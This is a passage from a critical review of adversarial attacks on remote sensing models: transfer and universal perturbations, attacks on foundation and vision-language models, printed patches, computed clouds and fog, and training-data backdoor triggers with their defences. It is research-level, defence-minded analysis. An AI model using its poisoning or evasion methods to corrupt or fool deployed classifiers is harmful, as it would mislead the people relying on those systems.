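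The comparison with FGSM has another problem. The printed procedure for Mixup-Attack keeps pixel values within their valid range but doesn't keep them within ε of their original values. Its five steps could therefore move a value by five units, while FGSM moves it by one. Iterated FGSM is the fairer comparison because it also takes five steps.

### The UAE-RS dataset

Xu and Ghamisi released their altered images as a dataset called UAE-RS, so that others could test classifiers without running an attack. For scene classification, it contains 1,050 images from UC Merced and 5,000 from AID, all made by running Mixcut-Attack on ResNet18. They tested 16 networks on it. Accuracy on AID was between 88% and 96% before the attack. On the altered images, it fell to 0.02% for ResNet18 and to 23.5% or less for the others. On the altered UC Merced images, the best network, RegNetX-8GF, had an accuracy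 of 40.8%.

They conclude that deeper networks generally resist black-box attacks better, but their figures for AID hardly support this. AlexNet, the shallowest of the 16, kept 18.3% accuracy on the altered images, about twice as much as ResNet101 (9.7%) or DenseNet201 (9.6%). Apart from the surrogate, ResNet18, the least accurate was the closely related ResNet50, at 6.2%. Similarity to the surrogate seems to explain these results better than depth does.

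A fixed set of images is convenient for comparing defences, and researchers have since tested denoising on this one. But it is easy to overrate as a test, because the images aren't adjusted to counter new defences, and a network may do well on them merely because it works differently from ResNet18.

The attacker in this experiment had no access to the victims' weights but still had almost everything else that a real attacker might lack. The surrogates learned from the same half of AID as their victims, with the same 30 classes, and the blends also came from those training images. Someone attacking a working system would have to guess its classes and find similar images, perhaps from another sensor or region.

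Transfer may also be weaker in other tasks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies networks that compare two images of a place and label what has changed. Attacks transferred directly between designs did far less damage than white-box attacks. The paper warns against treating this as security, since it didn't test better surrogates, queries to the victim or methods designed to improve transfer. Xu and Ghamisi's figures support the warning, since an attack that succeeds on 48% of images with an ordinary method may succeed on 82% with a method built to transfer.

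### One pattern for many images

"Universal" has two meanings in this literature. Xu and Ghamisi use it for an altered image that fools many models, and they compute a new perturbation for every image. Elsewhere, a universal perturbation usually means one fixed pattern that works on many images. An attacker can compute such a pattern in advance and add it to each new image. This would suit someone who had tampered with the software on a satellite or at a receiving station and had no time to attack each image separately.

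Qingyu Wang and colleagues made patterns of this kind in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*. They used PatternNet, a set of 30,400 overhead images in 38 classes. A small generator network turns random noise into a pattern, which the program adds to a batch of training images. The program then uses the classifier's errors to adjust the generator. Afterwards, it strengthens the pattern in the image regions that usually influence the classifier most and weakens it elsewhere. Fifty images per class were enough for training.

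The patterns fooled the networks they were made for on 94.7% to 97.1% of 9,158 other images. They also transferred to other networks. A pattern made on VGG16 fooled the similar VGG19 on 92.8% of images and two ResNets on about 86%, while one made on ResNet34 fooled VGG19 on 72.3%. The patterns may transfer because a pattern that has to work on thousands of images can't depend on the details of any one of them.

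The budget was 10, which must mean 10 brightness levels out of 255, or 4% of the range, because Wang and colleagues report perturbation lengths (ℓ2 norms) of between about 3,290 and 3,880. Changing all 196,608 values of an image by 10 levels gives a length of 10 × √196,608, or about 4,430. The final adjustment barely changed the success rate on VGG16, but it shortened the perturbation by 16%.

### Choosing the wrong label

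Both of these attacks succeed if the network gives any wrong label. Bai, Wang and Wen (2022), in *Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing*, computed fixed patterns that make a network give a chosen label. With a budget of 15 levels out of 255, they attacked four networks trained on EuroSAT and tried each of its ten classes as the target. In all 40 combinations of network and target, at least 97.5% of the test images received the chosen label, and in most, more than 99.9% did. About a tenth of the images already belonged to the target class, but this barely affects rates this high.

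One-step FGSM, aimed at the same labels, mostly scored 0%. But on AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet18, it scored between 94% and 99.9% for class 7 (housing, if the numbers follow the paper's list) and almost nothing for the other nine. A single large step seems to push nearly every image into the same class, whichever class the attacker targets, much like the clusters of wrong labels that Chen and colleagues had found.

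A pattern that turns every image into "forest" would soon attract attention, so Bai, Wang and Wen also made patterns meant to affect only one class, for instance by relabelling rivers as forest. They added a term to the loss that penalises changes in the labels of other classes. On EuroSAT, between 84% and 100% of the images in the attacked class received the chosen label, as did about 12% of all other images. Roughly one in nine of all those other images already belonged to the target class, so the pattern had little effect on other classes. On UC Merced the attack was less reliable, with success rates from 42% to 100%. Without the added term, a pattern computed from a single class also gave the chosen label to at least 60% of the images in other classes.

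These are white-box results. The paper presents its patterns as usable without the victim model, but computing them starts from that model, and its conclusion acknowledges that the transfer of targeted patterns has not been studied. Zhu and colleagues also compared the targeted version of their attack with white-box attacks. Neither comparison measures how much less often a targeted attack succeeds when transferred to another network.

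There is reason to expect targeted attacks to transfer much less often than untargeted ones. A perturbation that moves an image from "river" to "forest" on the surrogate may move it to "pasture" or "lake" on a victim whose boundaries differ slightly. The attack then succeeds if the goal was any wrong label, but fails if the goal was "forest". A black-box success rate for untargeted attacks is therefore weak evidence of an attacker's ability to make an airfield look specifically like farmland.

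### When the surrogate is public

A surrogate model resembles the victim model most closely when both start from the same weights. Developers who start from a public pretrained network often retrain only its last layer or two, and an attacker can download the same network. If f is the public network and h is the private layer on top, the victim model computes h(f(x)) for an image x. The attack is called grey-box because the attacker knows everything except h. A perturbation that badly distorts f(x) will probably cause a misclassification, whatever h is.

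Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, tested this with networks pretrained on ImageNet. They picked one neuron, meaning one of the numbers that the network produces just before its final layer, and searched for a fixed pattern that drives it far above its normal value. In symbols, they minimised

E[ (t − φ(x + δ))² ]

where φ is the neuron's value, t the value they wanted, and the average runs over 5,000 everyday ImageNet photographs. They got the best results with t set ten standard deviations above the neuron's average. A stronger version drives 12 neurons at once, chosen because their values tend to vary together. At no point did the attacker need an overhead image, a class list or an answer from the victim.

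The budget was 16/255, about 6% of the range. The table shows two classifiers' accuracy on AID under the 12-neuron attack, for each pretrained network the attacker used.

| Attacker's network | Victim built on ResNet18 | Victim built on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| The same pretrained network | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| The other ResNet | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| VGG19 | 38.0% | 38.1% |
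| VGG11 | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Sharing weights with the victim made the attack much stronger, but patterns from an unrelated network still cut accuracy by more than half. The advantage was small for a victim built on VGG11, whose accuracy was 16.1% when the attacker used the same weights and 18.9% when the attacker used VGG19. Bai and colleagues had retrained three layers of the VGG networks but only one layer of the ResNets, so the VGG victims shared less with the public network, though the difference in design may also matter.

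Freezing nearly all the layers gives the attacker the best possible conditions. Fine-tuning every layer moves the whole network away from the public version, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the attack weakens as the network changes.

### Attacks on foundation and vision-language models

Foundation models for remote sensing could make this problem worse. Training one is expensive, so many classifiers may come to depend on a few public models. An attacker who downloaded one of these models would then have a close surrogate for every classifier built on it. The models are also designed to work well with their weights frozen and a small layer on top, the arrangement that Bai and colleagues successfully attacked.

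Work on everyday photographs supports the concern. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a task-independent attack on a general vision model's attention mechanism and the vectors the model produces. The altered images disrupted various tasks that relied on the model.

There is little evidence for overhead images. *DARN* (2025) proposes a way to adapt foundation models and includes an attack on TerraMind, a foundation model for satellite data. The experiment covers six segmentation tasks, not scene classification, and uses one training run and single-step FGSM at 8/255, which is a weak test. It compares two ways of building on the same frozen model, so it can't show whether foundation models are easier or harder to attack than older networks.

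Vision-language models have received a more demanding test. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, attacked large models that answer questions about an overhead image in sentences. The attacker picks a target image, such as a forest, and alters a different image until the model describes it as if it were the target. Since the weights of the victim are out of reach, the attack uses several public image encoders from CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions:

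minimise (1/S) Σₛ D( fₛ(x + δ), fₛ(x_target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f₁ to f_S are the surrogate encoders and D measures how different two encodings are. CLIP's transformer encoders produce one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. Fu and colleagues argue that matching only the overall vector isn't enough, because a model that interprets an overhead scene combines small details with the wider setting. Their method also finds patches that both influence the encoder's representation of the image and respond to the target, and moves their vectors towards those of matching patches in the target image.

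They report that this beat earlier attacks and changed the answers of general models and of GeoChat, a model built for remote sensing. This is the best evidence so far that a targeted attack on overhead images can work without access to the victim's weights. The attack may not be fully black-box, since many vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative as their own image encoder. The target is also looser than a class label, because many different sentences can describe a forest scene, while a classifier with 45 classes has only one label for it.

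### Blur, haze and noise

Most robustness tests of these models involve ordinary damage to images, with no attacker. In the largest, *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied 12 kinds of damage to AID, including haze, cloud, compression, blur, noise and rotation, each at five strengths. For each of the first four models below, they trained one layer on top of the pretrained network. They used VHM and GeoChat, which answer in words, unchanged.

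| Model | Pretraining | Unaltered images | Average under damage | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | Filling in hidden parts of images | 84.6% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| SatMAE++ | Filling in hidden parts of images | 91.4% | 67.5% | 29.4% |
| RemoteCLIP (large) | Matching images with captions | 95.5% | 90.3% | 74.5% |
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | Matching images with captions | 97.4% | 91.8% | 71.0% |
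| VHM | Vision-language | 80.6% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| GeoChat | Vision-language | 65.9% | 61.7% | 48.7% |

Models that learned from text lost about 4 to 8 points of accuracy on average, and those that learned by filling in hidden parts of an image lost 12 to 29. The suggested explanation is that reconstructing images teaches a network to depend on fine detail, which blur and noise destroy, while captions teach it to recognise the scene as a whole. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training images, size and design. VHM lost the fewest points of any model, but GeoRSCLIP was still 15 points more accurate on the damaged images.

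Image damage can also make a model's confidence misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for 15 pretrained networks on segmentation tasks. Under the strongest motion blur, the error grew 4.75-fold on average for networks pretrained on overhead data and 3.47-fold for general ones, although both groups lost similar amounts of accuracy. Under the strongest noise, it grew about eightfold for the overhead group and sevenfold for the general group.

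These results help in choosing a model for hazy or blurred images, but, like Mei and colleagues' fog and rain rankings, they don't show which model would best withstand an attack. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested DINOv2, a foundation model trained on everyday images, with frozen weights and small added layers for classification and segmentation. The model handled flipping, blurring and JPEG compression well, but it failed under a white-box attack that changed pixel values by only about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 on average.

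## Printed patches, clouds and haze, 2020 to 2026

Nearly all the attacks described so far changed an image file. Mei and colleagues point out that most of those changes would be too faint for a camera to record. An attacker who can't edit the file needs a change that a camera can record. Researchers have studied printed patches and patterns shaped like clouds or fog, but have tested only the patches outdoors.

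### Patches that hide objects

Most patch research concerns object detectors, not scene classifiers. A detector considers many possible boxes in an image, gives each a confidence score, and reports only those that score above a threshold. A patch can therefore hide an aircraft by lowering the scores of the boxes around it below the threshold, without having to make the detector label the aircraft as something else.

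In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues designed patches to hide aircraft from an object detector. They only simulated the patches in stored images, as Czaja and colleagues had done in 2018. In 2022 Du and colleagues printed patches and filmed them from above, also to fool an object detector.

RAND, a US policy research organisation, also ran a field test. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a military force searching for a valuable target with cameras, radar and intercepted speech, while its opponent tried to hide the target. They left out attacks on image files because the opponent would first have to break into the force's network, and could then do more damage than altering pixels would.

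For the camera part, they attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m) as it drove through desert and dense foliage. They trained three Faster R-CNN detectors on different sets of overhead images. The attack was white-box, and one of the patches was computed using expectation over transformation so that it would work at several sizes.

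The patches cut detection rates to nearly zero when added digitally to the detectors' own image sets, but printed patches had much less effect. Without patches, all three detectors found the Jeep in most frames, although one often labelled it a building. With the printed patches, two of the detectors identified the Jeep as two separate objects at a height of about 100 feet (30 m). Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns.

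Zhang and colleagues don't give a detection rate for the printed patches, so we can't calculate how much less effective they were in the field than as digital images. The comparison is also imperfect because two of the detectors were trained on satellite images of towns and none had a class for Jeeps. Poorly matched detectors should, if anything, be easier to disrupt, so the patches' weak effect is still informative.

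### Height, light and placement

The limit of 100 feet applies to that camera and those patches. More generally, as in the 2018 simulation, a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. Suppose a video frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 50 m of ground when the drone is at 100 feet. A patch 1.5 m wide is then about 58 pixels across. At 400 feet it is about 14 pixels across, and in a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m it is only five, too few to keep much detail of any printed pattern.

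The patch would have to be about 17 m wide to fill 58 pixels in that satellite image. Zhang and colleagues expect that a real operation would need patches at least the size of football fields, since military aircraft may observe from hundreds of kilometres away. The estimate depends heavily on the camera, but both sizes are too big for a moving vehicle, so a building or an airfield is a more realistic place for the patch.

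The effect of light is less clear. Zhang and colleagues list lighting, camera angle and partly hidden objects among the difficulties of overhead images, but their test doesn't separate their effects from that of height. They kept the patches' colours within the valid range for images, but the printed colours may still look different on video in desert sunlight.

They also don't compare the patches on the Jeep with those on the ground. The benchmark by Mei and colleagues suggests that results for one placement may not hold for another. Faster R-CNN was the most resistant detector when patches lay outside the targets, but it wasn't in the top five when they lay on the targets, where Cascade R-CNN came first.

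### How far RAND's conclusion holds

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They argue that an attacker needs a lot of knowledge, can't control the camera's height or angle, and usually has cheaper ways to hide something. They recommend running detectors at several image scales and combining cameras with other sensors such as radar, which isn't affected by a printed patch that works against a camera.

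The field test supports the argument about scale well. The argument about knowledge is weaker, and the paper's own experiment counts against it. A small network that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly fell to 8% accuracy when the attacker had its weights, and to 18% when the attacker did not know its weights, training images or design. The experiment hardly shows that secrecy is a strong defence, though it probably understates how much secrecy helps in practice, because the attack was digital, the photographs were tiny, and the uninformed attacker's training images closely resembled the defender's.

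Another of their arguments concerns video. Even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would still give

30 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.3 detections per second

or one every 3.3 seconds, enough for a program to follow the vehicle. This assumes that failures in different frames are independent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer. The argument also gives no protection to a satellite that takes a single image.

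For radar, they simulated corner reflectors, metal objects that return a strong echo and appear as bright spots. They scored a detector by mean average precision, which combines the accuracy of its boxes and its labels. Reflectors at the centres of vehicles lowered the score from 57% to 32%, while reflectors in random places had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors over the vehicles, the detector scored 56%.

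That recovery supports their claim that an attack is useful only until the defender notices it. But an attack that hides something is hard to notice, because it leaves no detection to check. Zhang and colleagues concede this and say the risk could grow as methods improve.

### Finding the patch instead of the aircraft

A defender could also look for the patches themselves. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten tested this for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten patches from two published papers, at varying sizes and positions, into 1,667 satellite images from the RarePlanes dataset. He then trained a detector on four-fifths of these images to find each patch and kept the rest for validation.

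On 1,029 separate test images, the patch detector had an F1 score of 0.999. If each image contained one patch, that would mean about two mistakes. Van Etten argues that if patches are this easy to find, it doesn't much matter whether they confuse an aircraft detector. A bright pattern on a parked aircraft might even draw an analyst's attention to the aircraft.

The same ten patterns appeared in training and testing, so the score only measures how well a detector finds patterns it was trained on. A new patch might look quite different. The patches were also digital, so they lacked the blur, dirt and shadow of a printed sheet in a real satellite image.

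False alarms matter too, because hardly any real images would contain a patch. At one false alarm per 1,000 images, searching the Earth's land in squares of the size used in MEET would produce about 2.3 million false alarms. The F1 score doesn't measure the false alarm rate on ordinary images.

An attacker could respond by making patches less conspicuous, a possibility Van Etten raises but leaves to later work. Limiting a patch to colours that suit its surroundings can't make the best available patch any stronger, since an attacker without that limit could have chosen the same patch, and it may make it weaker. How much protection the In-Q-Tel result offers depends on how much strength a patch loses when it is disguised, which is an open question here.

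### What carries over to scene labels

Scene classifiers and object detectors use images from the same sensors, so a pattern that blurs away before it reaches a detector will also be missing from a classifier's input. Differences in printed colour, slanted views and shadows would also affect both.

Success rates against object detectors don't carry over to scene classifiers, because a patch covers a much smaller share of a scene than of a vehicle. A patch 1.5 m wide covers 28% of a vehicle measuring 4 m by 2 m, but only about 0.003% of a scene 256 m wide. An object detector might miss the vehicle while a scene classifier still labels the scene correctly from the surrounding roads and buildings.

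Hiding one aircraft is also a different task from changing an image's label from "airport" to "farmland". The classifier must assign the image some label, and a patch would have to outweigh the runways and terminals still visible in it. The simulated patch of 2018 remains the best evidence that a patch can do this, and neither RAND's test nor In-Q-Tel's provides stronger evidence.

### Clouds tuned by queries

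Clouds can cover a whole scene without looking out of place, which avoids the problem of size. In 2023 Tang and colleagues attacked aerial object detectors with simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) criticises the unnatural rings and triangles in those simulations, introduces a more convincing cloud and uses it against scene classifiers.

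The method starts with Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics for drawing smoke, marble and clouds. The program lays a grid over the image and puts an arrow at each corner of each square. For a given pixel, it compares the arrows at the four surrounding corners with the directions from those corners to the pixel:

s = g · d

Here g is the arrow and d is the line from the corner to the pixel. s is positive if the arrow points towards the pixel and negative if it points away. The program blends the four values, giving more weight to nearer corners, to make a smooth pattern of light and dark. It adds patterns from five grids, because coarse grids produce broad banks of cloud and fine ones produce wisps.

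The result is a mask M, which says how thick the cloud is at each pixel. The program then mixes the cloud into the original image x:

x′ = x · (1 − M) + c · M

where c is the colour of the cloud. Where M is 0 the ground is unchanged, and where it is 0.65, the largest value allowed, the cloud supplies 65% of the pixel's value.

The five grids have 5,709 arrows in total, too many to adjust by trial and error. A small generator network therefore produces all the arrows from 52 numbers. It learned from ordinary Perlin noise, which keeps its clouds looking natural. The attacker chooses these 52 numbers, five weights for mixing the grids and one number for thickness, for a total of only 58.

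To choose them, the attack uses differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradient. It begins with 100 random sets of numbers, each describing a cloud. For each one it builds a rival from three others:

v = r₁ + 0.5 · (r₂ − r₃)

The rival set takes most of its numbers from v and the rest from the set it may replace. The program draws a cloud from each set and sends both images to the classifier. It keeps the cloud that gives the true label the lower probability, with a small penalty for changing the image too much. This repeats until the label changes or the attack has used 3,000 queries. The attacker needs to know nothing about the classifier except the probabilities it returns.

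Across eight networks, the attack changed the label of an average of 90.7% of UC Merced images and 94.7% of NWPU-RESISC45 images (excluding the class "cloud"). Successful attacks took an average of 207 queries on the first set and 149 on the second. Square Attack, a query method that adds coloured blocks and stripes, succeeded more often, on 98.7% and 99.8% of images respectively, but its changes look much less natural.

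With 100 clouds in each round, an average of about 200 queries allows only about two rounds of evolution. Many attacks may have succeeded because one of the first few hundred clouds happened to fool the classifier. The experiments don't include a search with random clouds alone, which would show how much the tuning adds. If random clouds work nearly as well, ordinary clouds may also cause errors.

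### Fog tuned by gradients

Zhuang and colleagues made a fog version in April 2026, called FogFool. It also begins with Perlin noise, adding six patterns, each twice as fine as the one before and half as strong. But FogFool then adjusts the fog mask directly, using the gradient of a network whose weights the attacker has. With their settings, each pixel of the final image is

x′ = 0.4 · x + 0.48 · C + 0.12

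where x is the original value and C the value of the fog mask, both between 0 and 1. The scene keeps only 40% of its original contrast, so the fog is far from invisible.

The attack takes 20 steps. Each step moves every value of the mask by 1/255 in the direction that serves the attacker, then blurs the mask slightly. Together, the steps can move the mask by at most 20 brightness levels, which the factor of 0.48 reduces to fewer than ten in the image. FogFool is therefore best understood as heavy, fairly harmless fog containing a smooth adversarial perturbation that is not much larger than the usual budget of 8/255.

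In a control experiment, untuned fog of the same strength left most networks with more than 90% of their usual accuracy. When the attacker had the weights, tuned fog changed the labels of 96.8% of UC Merced images and nearly 100% of NWPU-RESISC45 images, so almost all of the damage comes from the tuning. Targeted attacks, which tune the fog to produce a label the attacker chooses, succeeded on 97.7% and 99.9% of images, respectively.

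The table compares the attacks' average success rates with and without access to the victim.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, 2024 | The victim's probabilities | 90.7% | 94.7% |
| Cloud, 2024 | One surrogate, no queries to the victim | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| Fog, 2026 | The victim's weights | 96.8% | 99.96% |
| Fog, 2026 | Three surrogates, no queries to the victim | 51.6% | 83.7% |

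Fog attacks seem to transfer better than cloud attacks, but the comparison isn't fair. FogFool used three surrogates at once, and the two studies attacked different sets of networks with different amounts of cover.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared FogFool with seven other transfer attacks. On NWPU-RESISC45 it clearly did best, scoring 83.7% against 76.3% for the runner-up, TI-FGSM. On UC Merced it led by only one point, mostly because of AlexNet, where it scored 44% against 19%. TI-FGSM did better on three of the five victim networks. Some of FogFool's successes must be images that plain fog would also have caused the networks to misclassify, which could account for its whole lead on UC Merced.

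The FogFool paper argues that different networks respond to fog in similar ways. To support this, it measures how similarly each attack shifts the networks' internal features, on a scale from 0 to 1. FogFool averaged 0.449 on NWPU-RESISC45, compared with 0.382 for the next best attack, but on UC Merced it practically tied with another method, at 0.394. The explanation therefore fits NWPU-RESISC45, the larger dataset, much better than UC Merced.

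Smooth patterns may also survive image cleaning better than fine noise. After a smoothing step meant to remove perturbations, FogFool still fooled DenseNet121 on 68% of images, whereas projected gradient descent fooled it on 24%. JPEG compression narrowed the gap, cutting FogFool's success rate on ResNet50 to 30%, compared with 28% for AutoAttack.

### A cloud attack with its own defence

In *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2024), Sun, Fu and colleagues attacked salient-object detection, which outlines whatever stands out most in an image, such as a ship or an oil tank, but does not label the scene. Their attack uses the target model's gradient to adjust the thickness of a simulated cloud and the brightness of the ground beneath it. A second network, trained to tell ordinary simulated clouds from adversarial ones, steers the attack away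 from clouds that look artificial.

DAFNet, the network under attack, had an F-measure (a version of the F1 score) of 0.905 on clear images from EORSSD, a public collection of overhead images. As with the fog, ordinary simulated clouds did little harm, lowering the score to 0.825, while adversarial clouds lowered it to 0.257.

Compared with ordinary cloud, the same clouds lowered the scores of three networks they weren't made for by only 0.07 to 0.09, while DAFNet's score fell by 0.57. An attacker without the target network's weights would gain little from this method as it stands.

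The defence, DefenseNet, is a separate network that tries to restore the clear image before the detector processes it, so an operator can add it without retraining the detector. It learned from pairs of clear and attacked images, some with extra random variation to prepare it for other attacks. With DefenseNet in place, DAFNet's score under adversarial clouds rose from 0.257 to 0.823, nearly equal to its score under ordinary clouds.

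It worked less well against attacks that were not part of its training. It restored the score to 0.724 against PGD, but only to 0.327 against VMI-FGSM, a momentum method. It also lowered the score on ordinary cloudy images from 0.825 to 0.775, which matters because most cloudy images have not been attacked. A second version, built on an existing haze-removal network, avoided this drop and scored 0.832 on ordinary clouds and 0.818 on adversarial ones.

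None of these attacks took the defence into account. Sun and colleagues computed them against DAFNet alone, although an attacker who knew about DefenseNet could compute a cloud against both networks together. The recovery to 0.823 is therefore a result against an unsuspecting attacker. (Many other defences have the same weakness.)

### Whether a computed cloud is a physical attack

Zhuang and colleagues call their fog "physically plausible", which describes how it looks. But all three weather attacks are digital. In each, a program changes a stored image, as the fast gradient sign method does.

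There is also no obvious way to reproduce FogFool outdoors. A UC Merced pixel covers about 0.3 m, so an attacker would have to shape the fog over a neighbourhood almost metre by metre, and even a light breeze of 5 m per second would move it about 16 pixels in a second. FogFool can also change the red, green and blue values of its mask separately, while real fog doesn't take a different tint at each point. Smoke could hide a site from everyone, but an attacker wouldn't need a neural network to do that.

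The cloud shape is useful to an attacker mainly as a disguise. Someone who has gained access to an image file could alter it heavily, and an analyst might mistake the changes for bad weather. But another satellite's image from the same hour could show a clear sky, and many users discard cloudy images before classifying them. An attacker who only wants an image discarded could paint in a thick, ordinary cloud, so computing one to fool the classifier makes sense only if the image must be kept and mislabeled.

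## Triggers planted through the training data, from 2021

The attacks described so far, including the cloud and fog attacks, try to fool a network trained on clean data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker slips altered images into the training set. The trained network labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives a wrong label that the attacker chose.

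Gu and colleagues introduced the standard backdoor attack, BadNets, in 2017. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a white square, and a target label, such as "river". They paste the square into some of the training images and change the labels of those images to "river". Anyone who trains a network on the collection unknowingly installs the backdoor. To use it, the attacker adds the same square to a new image, without needing to compute a gradient.

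### Why a network learns the trigger

Ordinary training does the work. For the cross-entropy loss L, the gradient with respect to the score z of the label y given in the training data is

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1

where p_y is the probability that the network currently gives that label. Suppose a picture of a golf course has a white square in the corner and carries the label "river". A network that already recognises golf courses might give "river" a probability of 1%. The gradient is then −0.99, so training pushes the river score up almost as hard as it can. Golf courses without the square keep their correct label, which leaves the square as the easiest thing for the network to connect with "river". Few clean images have such a square in that corner, so the new connection hardly affects them.

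Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness the network already has, a backdoor creates a new one, so the trigger can be simple and identical in every image. But the trigger works only on networks trained on the poisoned data, so Xu and colleagues class backdoors as non-transferable.

A backdoor test needs both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which here is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. If the target were "river", a network that labelled every image "river" would have a perfect success rate, but its owner would soon reject it for its low clean accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measures success only on images from classes other than the target, so that real rivers don't count as successes. Both figures depend on the poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker has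 altered.

### A white square in satellite images

geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has studied such attacks since 2019. In 2022 three of its members, Ethan Brewer, Jason Lin and Dan Runfola, published what Xu and colleagues describe as the first exploration of backdoors in satellite-image classifiers. They trained the convolutional network VGG-16 on UC Merced and on images of roads labelled by surface quality. Their trigger was a white square 25 pixels wide in the top left corner, which covers just under 1% of a UC Merced image.

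*Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) reports that susceptibility ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker combined and on features common in satellite images. Bright roofs may be one such feature, since a white square stands out less in a scene that already contains several. The range is as important as the maximum, because the backdoor might not work for the particular pair of labels an attacker has in mind.

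The team also tried two defences. Activation clustering records the outputs of a late layer for every training image with a given label. It reduces these to three numbers per image and uses k-means to sort the images into two groups. If the class contains poisoned images, they may form their own group, because the network classifies them by the trigger and the others by their content. Overhead classes are so varied that clean images may also form two groups, such as ploughed and green farmland.

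Neural Cleanse examines the trained network instead. For each class t, it searches for the smallest pattern that turns images of other classes into t:

minimise L(f(x with pattern Δ inside mask m), t) + λ · Σ|m|

The first term is small when the network f gives the label t. The second penalises the area of the mask, which marks the pixels that the pattern replaces. If the pattern must cover a large part of the image for nine classes but only a small corner for the tenth, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

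Brewer's team found both defences generally ineffective on the satellite data. They therefore proposed a version of activation clustering that accounts for similarity between classes, to diagnose vulnerability to poisoning.

### Hiding the trigger in broad patterns of light

Anyone who looks through the training images can spot a white square used as a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) spread the trigger over the whole image instead. A wavelet transform separates an image into broad patterns and fine detail. In its simplest form, it replaces two neighbouring pixels, say 100 and 120, with their average, 110, and half their difference, 10. Subtracting 10 from 110 and adding 10 to 110 recovers the original values.

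Applied along rows and columns, this gives a smaller image of averages and three sets of differences, which hold the horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Dräger and colleagues used a smoother wavelet and repeated the step on the averages, so each remaining average describes a block of roughly 4 × 4 pixels. They then blended these averages with those of a trigger image:

new averages = 0.6 × image averages + 0.4 × trigger averages

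Finally, they rebuilt the picture from the new averages and the original detail. If part of a field has an average brightness of 200 and the trigger image has 120 there, the result is 168, a change of 32 brightness levels and four times the usual adversarial budget of 8/255. The change is still harder to see than a pasted square because it adds no sharp edge and leaves the outlines of roofs and roads in place, so the picture looks as if it had been taken in different light.

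Dräger and colleagues took their trigger images from Xu and Ghamisi's black-box attacks. Mixup's averaged blend is harder to see than Mixcut's strips, which leave faint horizontal bands. The team poisoned 30% of the training images and relabeled each as the next class on the list, so every class had its own wrong label. The table shows the results for ResNet18. WaNet, another hidden trigger, warps the image slightly.

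| Trigger | UC Merced: clean accuracy | UC Merced: success | AID: clean accuracy | AID: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| WaNet | 82.7% | 21.3% | 76.8% | 23.9% |
| Wavelet, Mixup | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Wavelet, Mixcut | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

On UC Merced, the wavelet triggers were clearly better than the square on both measures. On AID, the square did about as well, and with the other three networks it succeeded slightly more often than either wavelet trigger. The size of the training sets may explain the difference. UC Merced supplied only 315 poisoned images, about 15 per class, from which the network had to learn 21 wrong labels. AID supplied 1,500, or about 50 per class.

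The wavelet step mainly helps with concealment. When Dräger and colleagues skipped the wavelet step and blended the whole Mixcut image into the UC Merced pictures, the attack succeeded slightly more often, at 91.2%, but the trigger was easier to see. Restricting the change to even broader patterns made the trigger less noticeable and the attack less effective. With Mixup on UC Merced, success fell from 73.3% to 34.4% when each average covered a block of about 32 × 32 pixels.

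These success rates count any wrong label as a success. Dräger and colleagues don't report how a network trained on clean data labels the triggered images, so the blending alone may cause some of the errors. They call the attack invisible, but Xu and colleagues, two of whom helped create it, concede that no trigger for overhead images was yet imperceptible. The hidden triggers still change an image's visual style.

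A trigger that covers the whole image also works better against segmentation networks. The white square caused errors in 9% to 42% of pixels, depending on the network and dataset, and the wavelet triggers in 83% to 90%. A corner square probably has little influence on the labels of distant pixels.

Researchers working on ordinary images have since tried to hide triggers more thoroughly. *3S-Attack* (2025) presents a trigger designed to be inconspicuous in an image's pixels, frequency patterns and meaning. The attacker only needs to supply poisoned images, without access to the training process.

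### Triggers in some colour bands

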